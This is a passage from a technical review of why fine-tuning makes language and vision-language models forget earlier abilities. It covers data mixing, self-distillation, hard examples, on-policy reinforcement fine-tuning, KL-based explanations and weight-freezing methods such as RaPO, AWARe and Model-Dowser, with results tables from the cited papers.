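Developers who run out of examples from one source often add another. The extra examples reduce the error that comes from having too few, but they can also move the training mixture away from the data on which the model will be tested. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe this trade-off. Suppose $n_1$ of the $n$ training examples come from a source at distance $\delta_1$ from the test data, and the rest from a source at distance $\delta_2$. If distances average in proportion to the number of examples, the mixture's distance is

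$$\delta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1 + \left(1 - \frac{n_1}{n}\right)\delta_2.$$

The numbers below are invented. A developer has 1,000 examples at distance 0.02 and can add more from a near source (0.05) or a far one (0.20). For simplicity, the test error is the distance plus $3/\sqrt{n}$, where the second term is the error due to limited data.

| Training set | Distance | $3/\sqrt{n}$ | Test error |
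|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original examples | 0.020 | 0.095 | 0.115 |
| 3,000 near examples added | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.090 |
| 9,000 near examples added | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.077 |
| 3,000 far examples added | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.202 |
| 9,000 far examples added | 0.182 | 0.030 | 0.212 |

The near source lowers the error and the far source raises it, although both add the same number of examples.

Real distances don't always average like this. For a broad family of measures that includes the KL divergence, the weighted average is only an upper limit on the mixture's distance, because the biases of two sources can cancel. If half the test photographs show indoor scenes and half show outdoor ones, an all-indoor set and an all-outdoor set each match the test data poorly, but an equal mixture of the two may match it exactly. Shen and colleagues prove that adding a source increases the distance if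 the source is further from the test data than the enlarged mixture is, by a margin that allows for this cancellation. A greater distance raises a theoretical upper limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself.

They trained models on hospital records, rather than images, to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They measured how often a model gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived (the AUC). For one hospital, a simple model scored 0.842 when trained on that hospital's own records. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. They measured similarity by how easily a classifier could tell two hospitals' records apart. Differences in patients' age, race and sex did not reliably predict which hospitals' records would help.

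These changes are small for a test set of 400 patients, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died. For another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with the three least similar sources.

The theory needs one adjustment for fine-tuning, because the developer may care about more than one kind of test. Adding broad visual instructions makes the training mixture less like the target task but more like general benchmarks. In Li and colleagues' mixing experiment, these instructions improved accuracy on other questions with little loss in performance on the target task.

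### Answers the model would not write itself

If a model assigns probability $p$ to a token of the training answer, the SFT loss pushes that token's score upwards with strength $1 - p$. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 produce a total push of 1, while ten with probability 0.1 produce a total push of 9. An answer in an unfamiliar style should therefore force larger changes than the same answer in the model's own style. If this explanation is right, developers could reduce forgetting by rewriting the answers in the model's style, without removing any examples.

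Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat, a text-only model. They showed the model each question with its reference answer and asked it to write its own response. For mathematics, they kept the response only if its final answer matched the reference. They then fine-tuned the model on these responses, a method they called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT).

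Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of calling software tools raised accuracy on tool use from 19.6% to 34.8% but lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 29.4% to 21.5%. With rewritten answers, tool use reached 36.6% and mathematics stayed at 29.1%. The effect on general helpfulness was larger. A judge preferred the base model's replies to an older model's 66.0% of the time. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, that rate was 23.4% with the original answers and 66.7% with the rewritten ones.

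Rewriting the answers reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it. After the same mathematics training, the share of safe replies to disguised harmful requests fell from 88.9% to 54.8% with the original answers and to 65.6% with the rewritten ones. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed under either method, so much of the damage seems to have been to how the model responded, not to what it knew.

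Yang, Pang and colleagues also varied the number of examples and plotted the results. With more examples, the tuned model's replies and weights differed more from the base model's, and its scores on mathematics, safety and helpfulness fell. If every run had the same number of epochs, the larger sets also took more update steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more steps.

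Their second sweep is more informative because it replaced a growing share of the original answers with rewritten ones without adding questions. As that share grew, the weights changed less, the replies stayed closer to the base model's, and the scores rose. The wording of the answers can therefore affect how much a model forgets, even when the amount of data is fixed.

### The same effect with images

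In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in vision-language models. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled the pieces and trained Qwen2.5-VL models to give the correct order. The base models solved none of these puzzles. The table shows the 3B model's accuracy, in percent, on the puzzles and on three existing benchmarks. In RefCOCO, the model has to give the coordinates of a described object.

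| Training | Update steps | Puzzles | RefCOCO | DocVQA | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 56.2 |
| SFT on answers alone | 200 | 53.0 | 6.1 | 81.6 | 49.2 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 | 70.0 | 74.2 | 90.3 | 51.7 |
| SFT on correct solutions saved during GRPO | 2,670 | 70.0 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 52.2 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 66.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 55.8 |

The run with by far the least training caused the most forgetting. It lasted 200 steps, which at a batch size of 16 covers only about 3,200 examples. A run twenty times as long caused less forgetting, so neither the number of examples nor the number of steps can explain the difference.

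Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's reasoning had high perplexity under the base model, while the solutions saved from GRPO were moderately likely. Training on the saved solutions harmed RefCOCO performance less than training on GPT-4o's reasoning did, in both the 3B and 7B models. But the 3B model's DocVQA scores were about the same with either kind of reasoning, and the training run on GPT-4o's text was about 50% longer. Familiar wording seems to reduce forgetting, though not equally for every ability.

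Unfamiliar wording does not fully explain the damage from bare answers either. The model had to output a list of digits, which resembles the coordinates in RefCOCO, and losses were sharpest on tasks with similar output formats. This training also reduced the 7B model's MMStar score from 62.8% to exactly zero, which suggests a change in how the model answers. GRPO preserved the most general ability, but its learning rate was a tenth of SFT's, so its advantage can't be attributed entirely to the type of training.

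### Newer forms of self-distillation

The name SDFT refers to two methods, as *iSDFT* (2026) points out. In the 2024 method, the model rewrites the dataset once and then trains on that fixed text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) introduced the other in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. In their method, the model keeps generating new answers as it trains, and a copy of the model that is also given a worked demonstration supplies the target probabilities for each token. They report better learning and much less forgetting than with ordinary SFT.

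*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes SDPO, a related method in which the copy sees feedback on the answer. In its experiments, training on successful answers that the copy had generated in advance taught the model less about programming and caused more forgetting than training on fresh answers.

However, training a model on its own fresh answers does not always prevent forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. SDPO learned mathematics better than GRPO at first, reaching 56.42% against 44.67%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.38% and its tool-use score to 9.93%, far below the base model's. GRPO finished above the base model in every category. When SDPO's copy of the model moved 5% of the way toward the current model at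 each step, performance collapsed after the third subject.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method uses the answers. SDPO sets a target for every token, so it also reinforces odd phrasing and errors in the copy's predictions, and these can build up as the model and its copy learn from each other. GRPO instead rewards or penalises whole answers. The simplest version of the unfamiliar-answer explanation, that a model's own text is safe to train on, is therefore wrong.

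### Hard examples

A few difficult examples may also do more damage than many easy ones. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reached this idea in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* by examining which examples GRPO uses. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, they receive the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the reward doesn't change the model. SFT, by contrast, trains on every example, including those the model never gets right.

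To test the idea, they sampled eight answers to each training question. They called a question easy if all eight were correct, hard if all eight were wrong and medium otherwise. After a short initial round of training on other examples, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with LoRA for 100 steps on equally large subsets. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy, in percent, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and two shifted sets, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-A (unusually difficult photographs).

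| Training examples | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the initial round | 78.26 | 57.32 | 41.13 |
| Easy | 79.22 | 59.37 | 42.16 |
| Medium | 85.52 | 58.67 | 42.49 |
| Hard | 85.34 | 43.25 | 34.93 |

Models learned the target task about equally well from hard and medium examples, but only the hard ones reduced accuracy on shifted images. The number of examples and training steps was the same, so neither explains the difference. The effect was much weaker for locating objects, where hard examples changed the 7B model's accuracy on two shifted sets by +0.43 and −0.97 points.

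In the full classification set, 13.5% of examples were hard. The table below compares training on the full set for one pass with training on only the easy and medium examples for the same number of steps.

| 7B model, 600 steps | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | 93.70 | 49.58 | 39.14 |
| SFT without hard examples | 91.44 | 55.90 | 44.57 |
| GRPO on all examples | 90.80 | 51.38 | 43.65 |

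Filtering lowered accuracy by 2.26 points on ordinary photographs and raised it by 5 to 6 points on the shifted sets. Even with filtering, accuracy on ImageNet-R was still slightly lower than before this training. When hard examples made up only 5% of the data, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 3.74 points lower than with none.

Lu and colleagues also trained on 100,000 images. Using only medium examples again lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by about 2 points and raised ImageNet-R accuracy by 10.76 points for the 3B model and 3.78 points for the 7B model. The larger set also covered twice as many classes, so comparing it with the smaller set does not isolate the effect of data volume.

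Hard examples produced larger gradients throughout training, as the unfamiliar-answer explanation predicts. An answer with a probability of 30% has about a 6% chance of not appearing in eight samples, so for most hard examples the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Scoring also required the exact ImageNet label, so some hard images may show objects that the model recognises but names differently. Others may be mislabelled or difficult to identify. The experiments do not separate these cases, and filtering could remove rare but important examples along with the bad ones.

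With VLAA-Thinking, by contrast, the smaller set of high-perplexity solutions lowered reasoning scores less than the larger set.

### Instructions about the form of the answer

A model can also learn to ignore part of the prompt if that part never matters during training. For example, if no training question specifies an answer format, the model can reach a low loss without learning to follow format instructions. Training on more of these questions should make the model more likely to ignore such instructions, and adding a modest number of examples that include them should make it less likely to do so.

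Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* by adding a vision encoder and projector to two text-only assistants. They fine-tuned the resulting models on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a common visual instruction dataset that specifies no output formats. The tuned models followed text instructions less well than the original assistants. For instance, a tuned model replied with a full sentence containing the right word when it was told to answer only "positive" or "negative" about a film review.

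The tests covered nine text classification datasets with three kinds of label: natural labels, arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", and labels with their usual meanings reversed, so that the model had to call a good review "negative". The score combined recall (the share of the correct label's words that appeared in the answer) with a penalty for extra words.

To isolate the effect of format instructions, Shiono and colleagues made two sets of 5,000 examples from the same photographs, one with instructions such as using only lowercase letters and one without. Models trained with the instructions scored higher, both with photographs and when captions replaced them, so the visual input was not the cause.

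Adding the 5,000 examples with instructions to LLaVA-Instruct-150K, where they made up about 3% of the total, restored much of the lost ability. With Llama 3.1 as the language model, the combined score rose but recall hardly changed (from 66.9% to 67.4%), so most of the gain came from leaving out extra words. With Llama 2, recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so format was only part of that model's problem.

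GPT-4 wrote the added answers. In a manual check of 100 examples, only 83% followed their own format instructions, but the examples still helped. Adding them changed the score on a test of general visual understanding by −1.0 point for Llama 2 and +3.6 points for Llama 3.1.

### More samples can hurt without any shift

All the explanations so far involve something unsuitable in the data. A classical result shows that more examples can raise test error even when training and test data come from exactly the same source. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, considers a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The training labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Training starts with all weights at zero and continues until the error stops falling. With fewer examples than weights ($n < d$), the model ends up fitting every label exactly,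 noise included. Its expected test error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is approximately

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{d}\right)\lVert \beta \rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n},$$

where $\lVert \beta \rVert^2$ is the squared length of the true weight vector. The first term falls as the model learns more of the true weights. The second comes from fitting the noise, and it grows without limit as $n$ approaches $d$. Near that point, only a few sets of weights can fit all the labels, and they tend to be very large. Once $n$ exceeds $d$, an exact fit is no longer possible, the noise starts to average out, and the error falls again as $\sigma^2 d/(n-d)$. This rise and second fall is called sample-wise double descent.

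The table works this out for $d = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. In the middle column, training starts from zero weights, at a squared distance of 1 from the true weights, as in Nakkiran's example. In the last column, it starts from closer weights, at a squared distance of 0.01, and this distance replaces $\lVert \beta \rVert^2$ in the formula.

| Training examples $n$ | Error, starting from zero | Error, starting close to the truth |
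|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.015 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.091 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.990 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

When the model starts from zero, the error falls until about 900 examples, rises more than fivefold by 990 and then falls again, reaching its lowest value in the table at 2,000. The error also rises when the model has a good starting point, but after far fewer examples. Such a model has less to learn, so fitting noise soon adds more error than new examples remove.

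The main reason to doubt that double descent happens in fine-tuning is that most runs don't fit their training answers exactly. They last one or a few epochs, and many developers stop when validation loss begins to rise. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) shows that a well-chosen penalty on large weights can also reduce the peak in test error. Low learning rates and KL penalties may have a similar effect, since they keep the model near its starting point.

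There are also far fewer training targets than weights. If 100,000 answers contain 100 tokens each, they provide 10 million targets for a language model with several billion weights. But counting weights is only a rough guide for deep networks, and LoRA trains far fewer of them. The effect is most plausible when a model trains repeatedly on a small, noisy dataset until it has memorised it. Nakkiran cites earlier work that found such rises in deep networks.

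### When selecting the data does not help

Removing the least suitable sources should prevent much of the loss if the content of the examples fully explained it. *LINGUDISTILL* (Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) tried this with nanoVLM, a small vision-language model with 460 million parameters. The paper compared fine-tuning on 17 sources of visual questions, captions and documents with fine-tuning on only the eight that depended most on language and reasoning. Both runs lasted 4,000 steps and used the same number of tokens.

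| Training | Text-only tests | Documents and text in images |
|---|---|---|
| None (original nanoVLM) | 0.444 | 0.629 |
| SFT on all 17 sources | 0.382 | 0.592 |
| SFT on the eight language-heavy sources | 0.384 | 0.587 |
| LinguDistill on all 17 sources | 0.444 | 0.557 |

Choosing the language-heavy sources made almost no difference to the text-only test scores. LinguDistill used all the sources and restored the average score to its original level by changing the training objective. It adds a penalty, only on the language-heavy sources, that keeps the model's predictions close to those of a teacher, the text-only language model from which nanoVLM was built. The teacher's weights stay frozen, and its attention blocks take the vision-language model's internal vectors as input, so its predictions can depend on the image.

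The recovery seems to involve knowledge as well as style. On school science questions, LinguDistill corrected 854 answers that ordinary fine-tuning had got wrong, but missed 498 that ordinary fine-tuning had got right. Irawan and colleagues report that the earlier mistakes were wrong answers, not formatting errors.

The method also made the model worse at copying text from images. The model sometimes turned meaningless strings into real words, such as "PEAEC" into "peace", or took a value from the wrong field of a form. Applying the penalty to every source harmed these skills far more, lowering the document average to 0.461.

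These results come from one small model and a single run of each method. The eight language-heavy sources consist of questions about images, most with short answers. The experiment shows that choosing among these visual datasets was not enough to preserve the model's language ability, but it does not test whether adding ordinary text would have done so.

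## Which changes to training prevent the loss

Most proposed remedies for forgetting change one part of training, so their results also test explanations of why forgetting happens. Mixing in general data should help if the model forgets because the new data doesn't use its old abilities. Training on the model's own answers should help if the cause is unfamiliar answers in the new data, and freezing most of the weights should help if the cause is how much of the network changes. A remedy can also preserve old abilities by making the model learn less, so its performance on the target task has to be measured too.

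### Mixing in general data

In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an InternVL model to name narrow categories such as bird species and aircraft models. In one run, they trained it on 665,000 general visual instructions and then on the fine-grained data. In another, they mixed the two, sampling equally from each.

| Test | General data only | General, then fine-grained | Both together |
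|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 65.31 | 48.67 | 65.02 |
| ChartQA | 27.36 | 13.45 | 26.79 |
| DocVQA | 42.43 | 20.36 | 41.11 |
| InfographicsVQA | 30.27 | 18.89 | 28.34 |
| MathVista | 22.6 | 16.7 | 23.2 |
| POPE | 87.6 | 83.39 | 87.6 |
| Average of six fine-grained tests | not reported | 85.8 | 85.4 |

Training on the fine-grained data last halved the DocVQA and ChartQA scores. Joint training prevented nearly all of this loss but left the fine-grained average 0.3 points lower. Aircraft accuracy dropped the most, from 68.4% to 66.03%, while accuracy on birds, food and dogs was slightly higher.

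Both runs used the same data sources, so the fine-grained examples are not harmful in themselves. Limited capacity is also a poor explanation, because the jointly trained model learned both kinds of task. The result fits the drift account better, since gradients from general examples kept in the mixture until the end would keep correcting updates that damage general ability.

Joint training requires repeating the general instruction stage, but most developers start from a finished model whose training data they don't have. The model in this experiment was also fairly weak at the start. Its DocVQA score of 42 was less than half of Qwen2.5-VL's, so the experiment doesn't show that public instruction data could protect a much stronger model. Li and colleagues did find that mixing such data into the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-VL helped, and in text-only models 1% of replayed pretraining text was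 often enough.

Replay helped less in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), where Qwen2.5-VL-3B learned three visual tasks in sequence. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 4.4 points. Replay at a 25% rate reduced the drop to 2.8 points, but average accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.9%.

### Writing robot actions as text

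Developers of robot-control models often mix web images and questions into the robot data. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the right proportion is hard to find. A mixture that preserves the model's general ability may leave it poor at controlling the robot. Testing each candidate mixture requires training a model with billions of parameters, then evaluating it both on visual questions and on a real robot.

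Many robot-control models represent movements with the tokens that the language model uses least, which makes the training answers about as unfamiliar as they could be. Hancock and colleagues instead wrote the movements as ordinary text. They used Google's Gemini to divide recorded robot demonstrations into steps and describe each step in three parts: the immediate subtask, the general direction of movement and the distances to move. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma 3 12B assigned these descriptions much higher probability than it assigned the same movements in rare tokens.

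Hancock and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA on the robot data alone. The resulting model, VLM2VLA, kept over 85% of the base model's performance on visual questions. To isolate the effect of the wording, they trained a second version on the same data with each digit replaced by one of the ten least likely tokens. The version with ordinary digits learned to control the robot better, so using familiar tokens did not reduce performance on the target task in that comparison.

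The method has other drawbacks. The model controls only the position of the robot's gripper, not its rotation, and has to write out a plan before moving. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks after each round of actions whether to repeat the subtask or go on. The model also lost some visual ability. Retaining 85% of a score of 80, for example, would leave 68.

### Training on the model's own answers

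Most tasks already have answers in ordinary language, so developers need another way to make those answers familiar to the model. Reinforcement fine-tuning does this automatically, because the model trains on answers it has just sampled (on-policy data).

In the jigsaw experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the difference is even clearer in the 7B model than in the 3B model. The table gives scores after training on shuffled photographs. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image.

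| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Steps | Puzzles | RefCOCO | DocVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| SFT on answers alone | 400 | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 16.3 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 74.1 |
| SFT on correct solutions saved during GRPO | 3,000 | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 86.0 |

GRPO preserved almost all of the model's existing abilities but needed many more training steps. SFT on solutions saved from the GRPO run learned the puzzles in about a ninth as many steps, with moderate losses on other tasks. That count leaves out the GRPO run needed to produce the solutions. The puzzle scores come from only 100 test images, so the gap between 75% and 81% could be due to chance.

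Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a training step on one example changes the probability of an unrelated old answer. Training on bare puzzle answers changed these probabilities much more than training on answers with reasoning. This agrees with the benchmark losses and helps explain how 400 steps could do more damage than 4,100.

*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares SFT and GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It addresses the problem of unequal learning rates by varying both the learning rate and the length of training. GRPO caused little forgetting at every setting. With SFT, high learning rates improved accuracy on the target photographs but caused severe forgetting on other data.

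In a second experiment, the researchers tested for lasting damage. After fine-tuning Qwen2-VL on spatial reasoning, they took out its vision encoder and trained it again. The encoder from the SFT run still did worse than the original, while the one from the GRPO run did about as well. This suggests that SFT had changed more than the model's answering habits, although longer retraining might have repaired the encoder.

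### Why on-policy training helps

GRPO differs from SFT mainly in that it trains on the model's own answers, lowers the probability of wrong ones, and usually includes a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* separates the effects of the first two by comparing four methods on science questions with a text-only model. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that used both good and bad answers from outside the model behaved like SFT. The source of the answers therefore affected forgetting more than training on wrong answers did.

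*Retaining by Doing* reaches the same conclusion for other text-only models and finds that GRPO usually forgets little even without the KL penalty. It also tests a method that takes less compute, in which the model writes new answers at the start of each epoch and then trains on the correct ones with SFT. This greatly reduced forgetting while matching or exceeding ordinary SFT on the target task. Answers written once by the base model were not enough, because by the second epoch the model has changed and the old answers no longer quite match what it would write.

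The evidence on the KL penalty is less consistent for vision-language models. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, the model trained with the penalty scored 88.5 on POPE when it reasoned before answering, compared with 74.2 for the model trained without it. When the models answered directly, the scores were 84.0 with the penalty and 87.6 without it. The model trained without the penalty could therefore still recognise the objects, and its lower score after reasoning came from how it reasoned about them or reported its answer.

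On-policy training also helps in robot control, but it may need to be combined with other protections. *VLA-OPD* (2026) reports that SFT on recorded demonstrations reduced success on two held-out object tasks almost to zero. Models that practised with their own actions largely avoided this drop, whether they learned from rewards or from a teacher's corrections. But *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that models retained their earlier skills only when the researchers combined on-policy training with a large pretrained model and LoRA.

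### Distance from the base model

*RL's Razor* explains the advantage of on-policy training through the KL divergence from the base model. If $\pi_0$ gives the base model's probability for each answer $y$ and $\pi$ the fine-tuned model's, the divergence on question $x$ is

$$K(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

and the measure is its average over questions from the new task. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks.

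Suppose a photograph shows a piece of furniture that can correctly be called a sofa or a couch. The base model answers "sofa" 80% of the time and "couch" 20%. The table compares three fine-tuned models that are always correct.

| "Sofa" | "Couch" | $K(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ | $K(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| 1% | 99% | 3.19 | 1.54 |

A reward that accepts either word does not push the model away from 80% "sofa" and 20% "couch". If every training label is "couch", SFT moves the model down the table without making it more accurate. The last column swaps the two models, giving $K(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. This levels off as "sofa" disappears, whereas $K(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ keeps growing because it heavily penalizes losing an answer that was likely under the base model.

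The main test of this idea used a small network that had learned to label both handwritten digits and clothing. The researchers then trained it only on digits, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, and measured how much of its ability to label clothing it lost. A curve based on $K(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse, $K(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights or activations had moved explained 34% to 58%. In language models, $K(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ explained 71% of the variation.

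The digit task was simple enough that the fully correct set of labels closest to the base model could be calculated. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Because the algorithm was ordinary SFT, this is the paper's best evidence that the choice of answers protects old abilities.

The theory does not fully match the measurements, however. The accompanying proof shows that, under certain conditions, learning from right-or-wrong rewards leads to the fully correct model with the smallest $K(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, the reversed version. The proof as it stands cannot use the other version, $K(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, because that would be infinite for any model that never gave a wrong answer the base model sometimes gave.

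Divergence on the new task can also be high because of necessary learning rather than harmful change. Qwen2.5-VL solved none of the jigsaw puzzles at first, so a model that solves most of them must answer very differently. GRPO training produced this change with almost no forgetting. Divergence is therefore most useful for comparing models that have learned the new task equally well.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning also forgets

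Most of these comparisons involve one new task or a few clearly distinct ones. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a harder case. They divided 200 image categories into ten groups and trained Qwen2-VL-2B on one group at a time, without replay. Each category had only five training images, so each group had 100. They also trained on DomainNet, where the categories stay the same but the image style changes.

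Each cell below gives final accuracy followed by forgetting, in percentage points. Forgetting is the average drop from the best accuracy on each earlier group. In joint training, the model trains on all the groups together.

| Sequence | SFT | GRPO | RaPO | Joint GRPO, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 10 groups of categories | 64.5 / 39.8 | 74.7 / 20.0 | 85.9 / 4.7 | 91.5 |
| Bird species, 10 groups of categories | 19.1 / 71.3 | 28.7 / 45.5 | 45.2 / 19.1 | 52.2 |
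| DomainNet, 6 styles of image | 63.1 / 1.3 | 64.5 / 0.3 | 66.3 / 0.2 | 68.5 |

GRPO forgot less than SFT but still lost 20 points on ImageNet-R and 45 on birds. The training sets were small, so a developer can't assume that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is safe. Changes in the set of answers did far more harm than changes in the images, and even SFT forgot very little when only the image style changed.

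RaPO, the method that Lou and colleagues propose, adds a reward for staying close to the model from the previous task. For each sampled answer, it computes the drift $d$. This is the average, over the answer's tokens, of the log-probability under the current model minus that under the previous one, with negative values set to zero. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.5\, e^{-20d}.$$

Ordinary GRPO would give two correct answers with $d = 0.01$ and $d = 0.10$ the same reward of 1. RaPO gives them 1.41 and 1.07, so training favours the one closer to the previous model. RaPO also smooths the scaling of rewards when the task changes. In these tests, it did not reduce performance on the target tasks, and both final accuracy and retention rose.

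To test whether drift matters, Lou and colleagues changed the rewards in groups where every answer was correct. Rewarding only the low-drift answers reduced forgetting, and rewarding only the high-drift ones increased it. This shows that controlling drift is useful. It is weaker evidence about why ordinary GRPO causes forgetting, because there the reward has no effect when every answer in a group is correct. The cause would have to lie in groups with both right and wrong answers, where GRPO reinforces all the correct ones equally, whatever their drift.

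Simple penalties on changes to the weights barely reduced forgetting in SFT. On ImageNet-R, forgetting was 39.4 points with a penalty on changes to all weights and 37.8 with one that focused on important weights. Penalising changes in the model's outputs reduced it to 26.8. This agrees with the digit experiment, in which changes in the outputs predicted forgetting better than changes in the weights did.

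*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies made reinforcement fine-tuning look safer than it is. Some used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may already have included similar material. The jigsaw study trained on only one task. Luo and colleagues therefore chose five visual-reasoning datasets from 2025, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, with 1,400 to 8,000 training examples each. Reinforcement fine-tuning on these datasets in sequence caused substantial forgetting.

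They trace this to where GRPO applies its KL penalty. The penalty compares the models on questions from the current task, but forgetting depends on how answers to earlier questions change. For an earlier task, they prove that

$$|\text{old score} - \text{new score}| \le B \sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\, \bar{K}}.$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $\bar{K}$ the average divergence per token on the old task. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, $B = 1$. With $\bar{K} = 0.02$ and one-letter answers, the score can change by at most 10 points. With answers of up to 100 tokens, the limit is 100 points, which is the full range of the score. The formula shows that drift should be measured on old-task data, but it is too loose to predict forgetting in long answers.

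In their experiments, the usual KL penalty did not reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. Their method records which weights changed most during earlier tasks and penalises changing them again. It needs no old data and reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tested. Together with RaPO, this suggests that on-policy training lowers the risk of forgetting but does not remove it, especially when a model learns many tasks in a row.

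### Changing fewer weights

Freezing part of the model protects against forgetting with fewer resources. Zhu and colleagues showed that the choice of component matters, and later methods select individual weights or small blocks. *AWARe* (2026) uses an activation-based score to identify important weights and freezes them. The table shows its results, as percentages, for Qwen2.5-VL after training on medical questions.

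| Method | Medical questions | DocVQA | HallusionBench | V*Bench | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.7 | 94.7 | 77.0 | 62.0 | 74.0 |
| SFT | 52.1 | 59.9 | 33.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| AWARe | 47.7 | 91.3 | 76.0 | 65.0 | 73.0 |

AWARe kept nearly all of the general ability but gained about a quarter less than SFT on the medical task (12.0 points instead of 16.4). Some SFT scores were as low as 1% and 4%, so much of the loss AWARe prevented was probably a change in answer format.

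LoRA also restricts the update, but it can fail to prevent forgetting at high rank. In *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation*, fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights on ImageNet lowered its zero-shot performance on other data by an average of 16.24%, and LoRA at rank 128 lowered it by 17.12%. The paper proposes attaching a learned switch to each LoRA block and penalising switches that stay on. With 6.25% of the blocks active, accuracy on ImageNet was about as high as with ordinary LoRA, and no zero-shot score fell by more than 5.73%.

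The same paper tests whether it matters which blocks stay active, using DINO, an image-only model. With 6.94% of the blocks active, the learned selection reached 86.61% on CIFAR-100 and retained 86.76% on ImageNet categories. A random selection of the same size reached 84.52% and retained 86.50%. The learned selection improved learning by about 2 points but barely affected retention, so in this case the protection came from how few blocks changed, not which ones.

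Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, instead try to identify the weights that matter for old abilities. They give the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$ the score

$$S_{ij} = \lVert J_i \rVert \cdot |W_{ij}| \cdot |h_j|,$$

where $h_j$ is the strength of the input, $W_{ij}$ the weight, and $\lVert J_i \rVert$ how much the final output changes when unit $i$ changes. A large weight of 0.8 on an almost silent input of 0.01 scores 0.008 if the sensitivity is 1. A small weight of 0.1 on an input of 2 scores 0.2, so it is 25 times as important. The method freezes the highest-scoring weights in each layer and trains the rest. To measure the inputs without pretraining data, it gives the model random tokens and lets it write its own prompts.

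Hwang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and NVILA, another open vision-language model, on captioning, image classification and visual question answering. Forgetting worsened as they trained more layers of the language model. Methods that merge the old and new weights after training performed rapidly worse once the earlier layers had changed, while Model-Dowser better balanced performance on old and new tasks. This limits how far the good results from merging in CLIP and text models apply, since the old and new weights in those models still worked well together.

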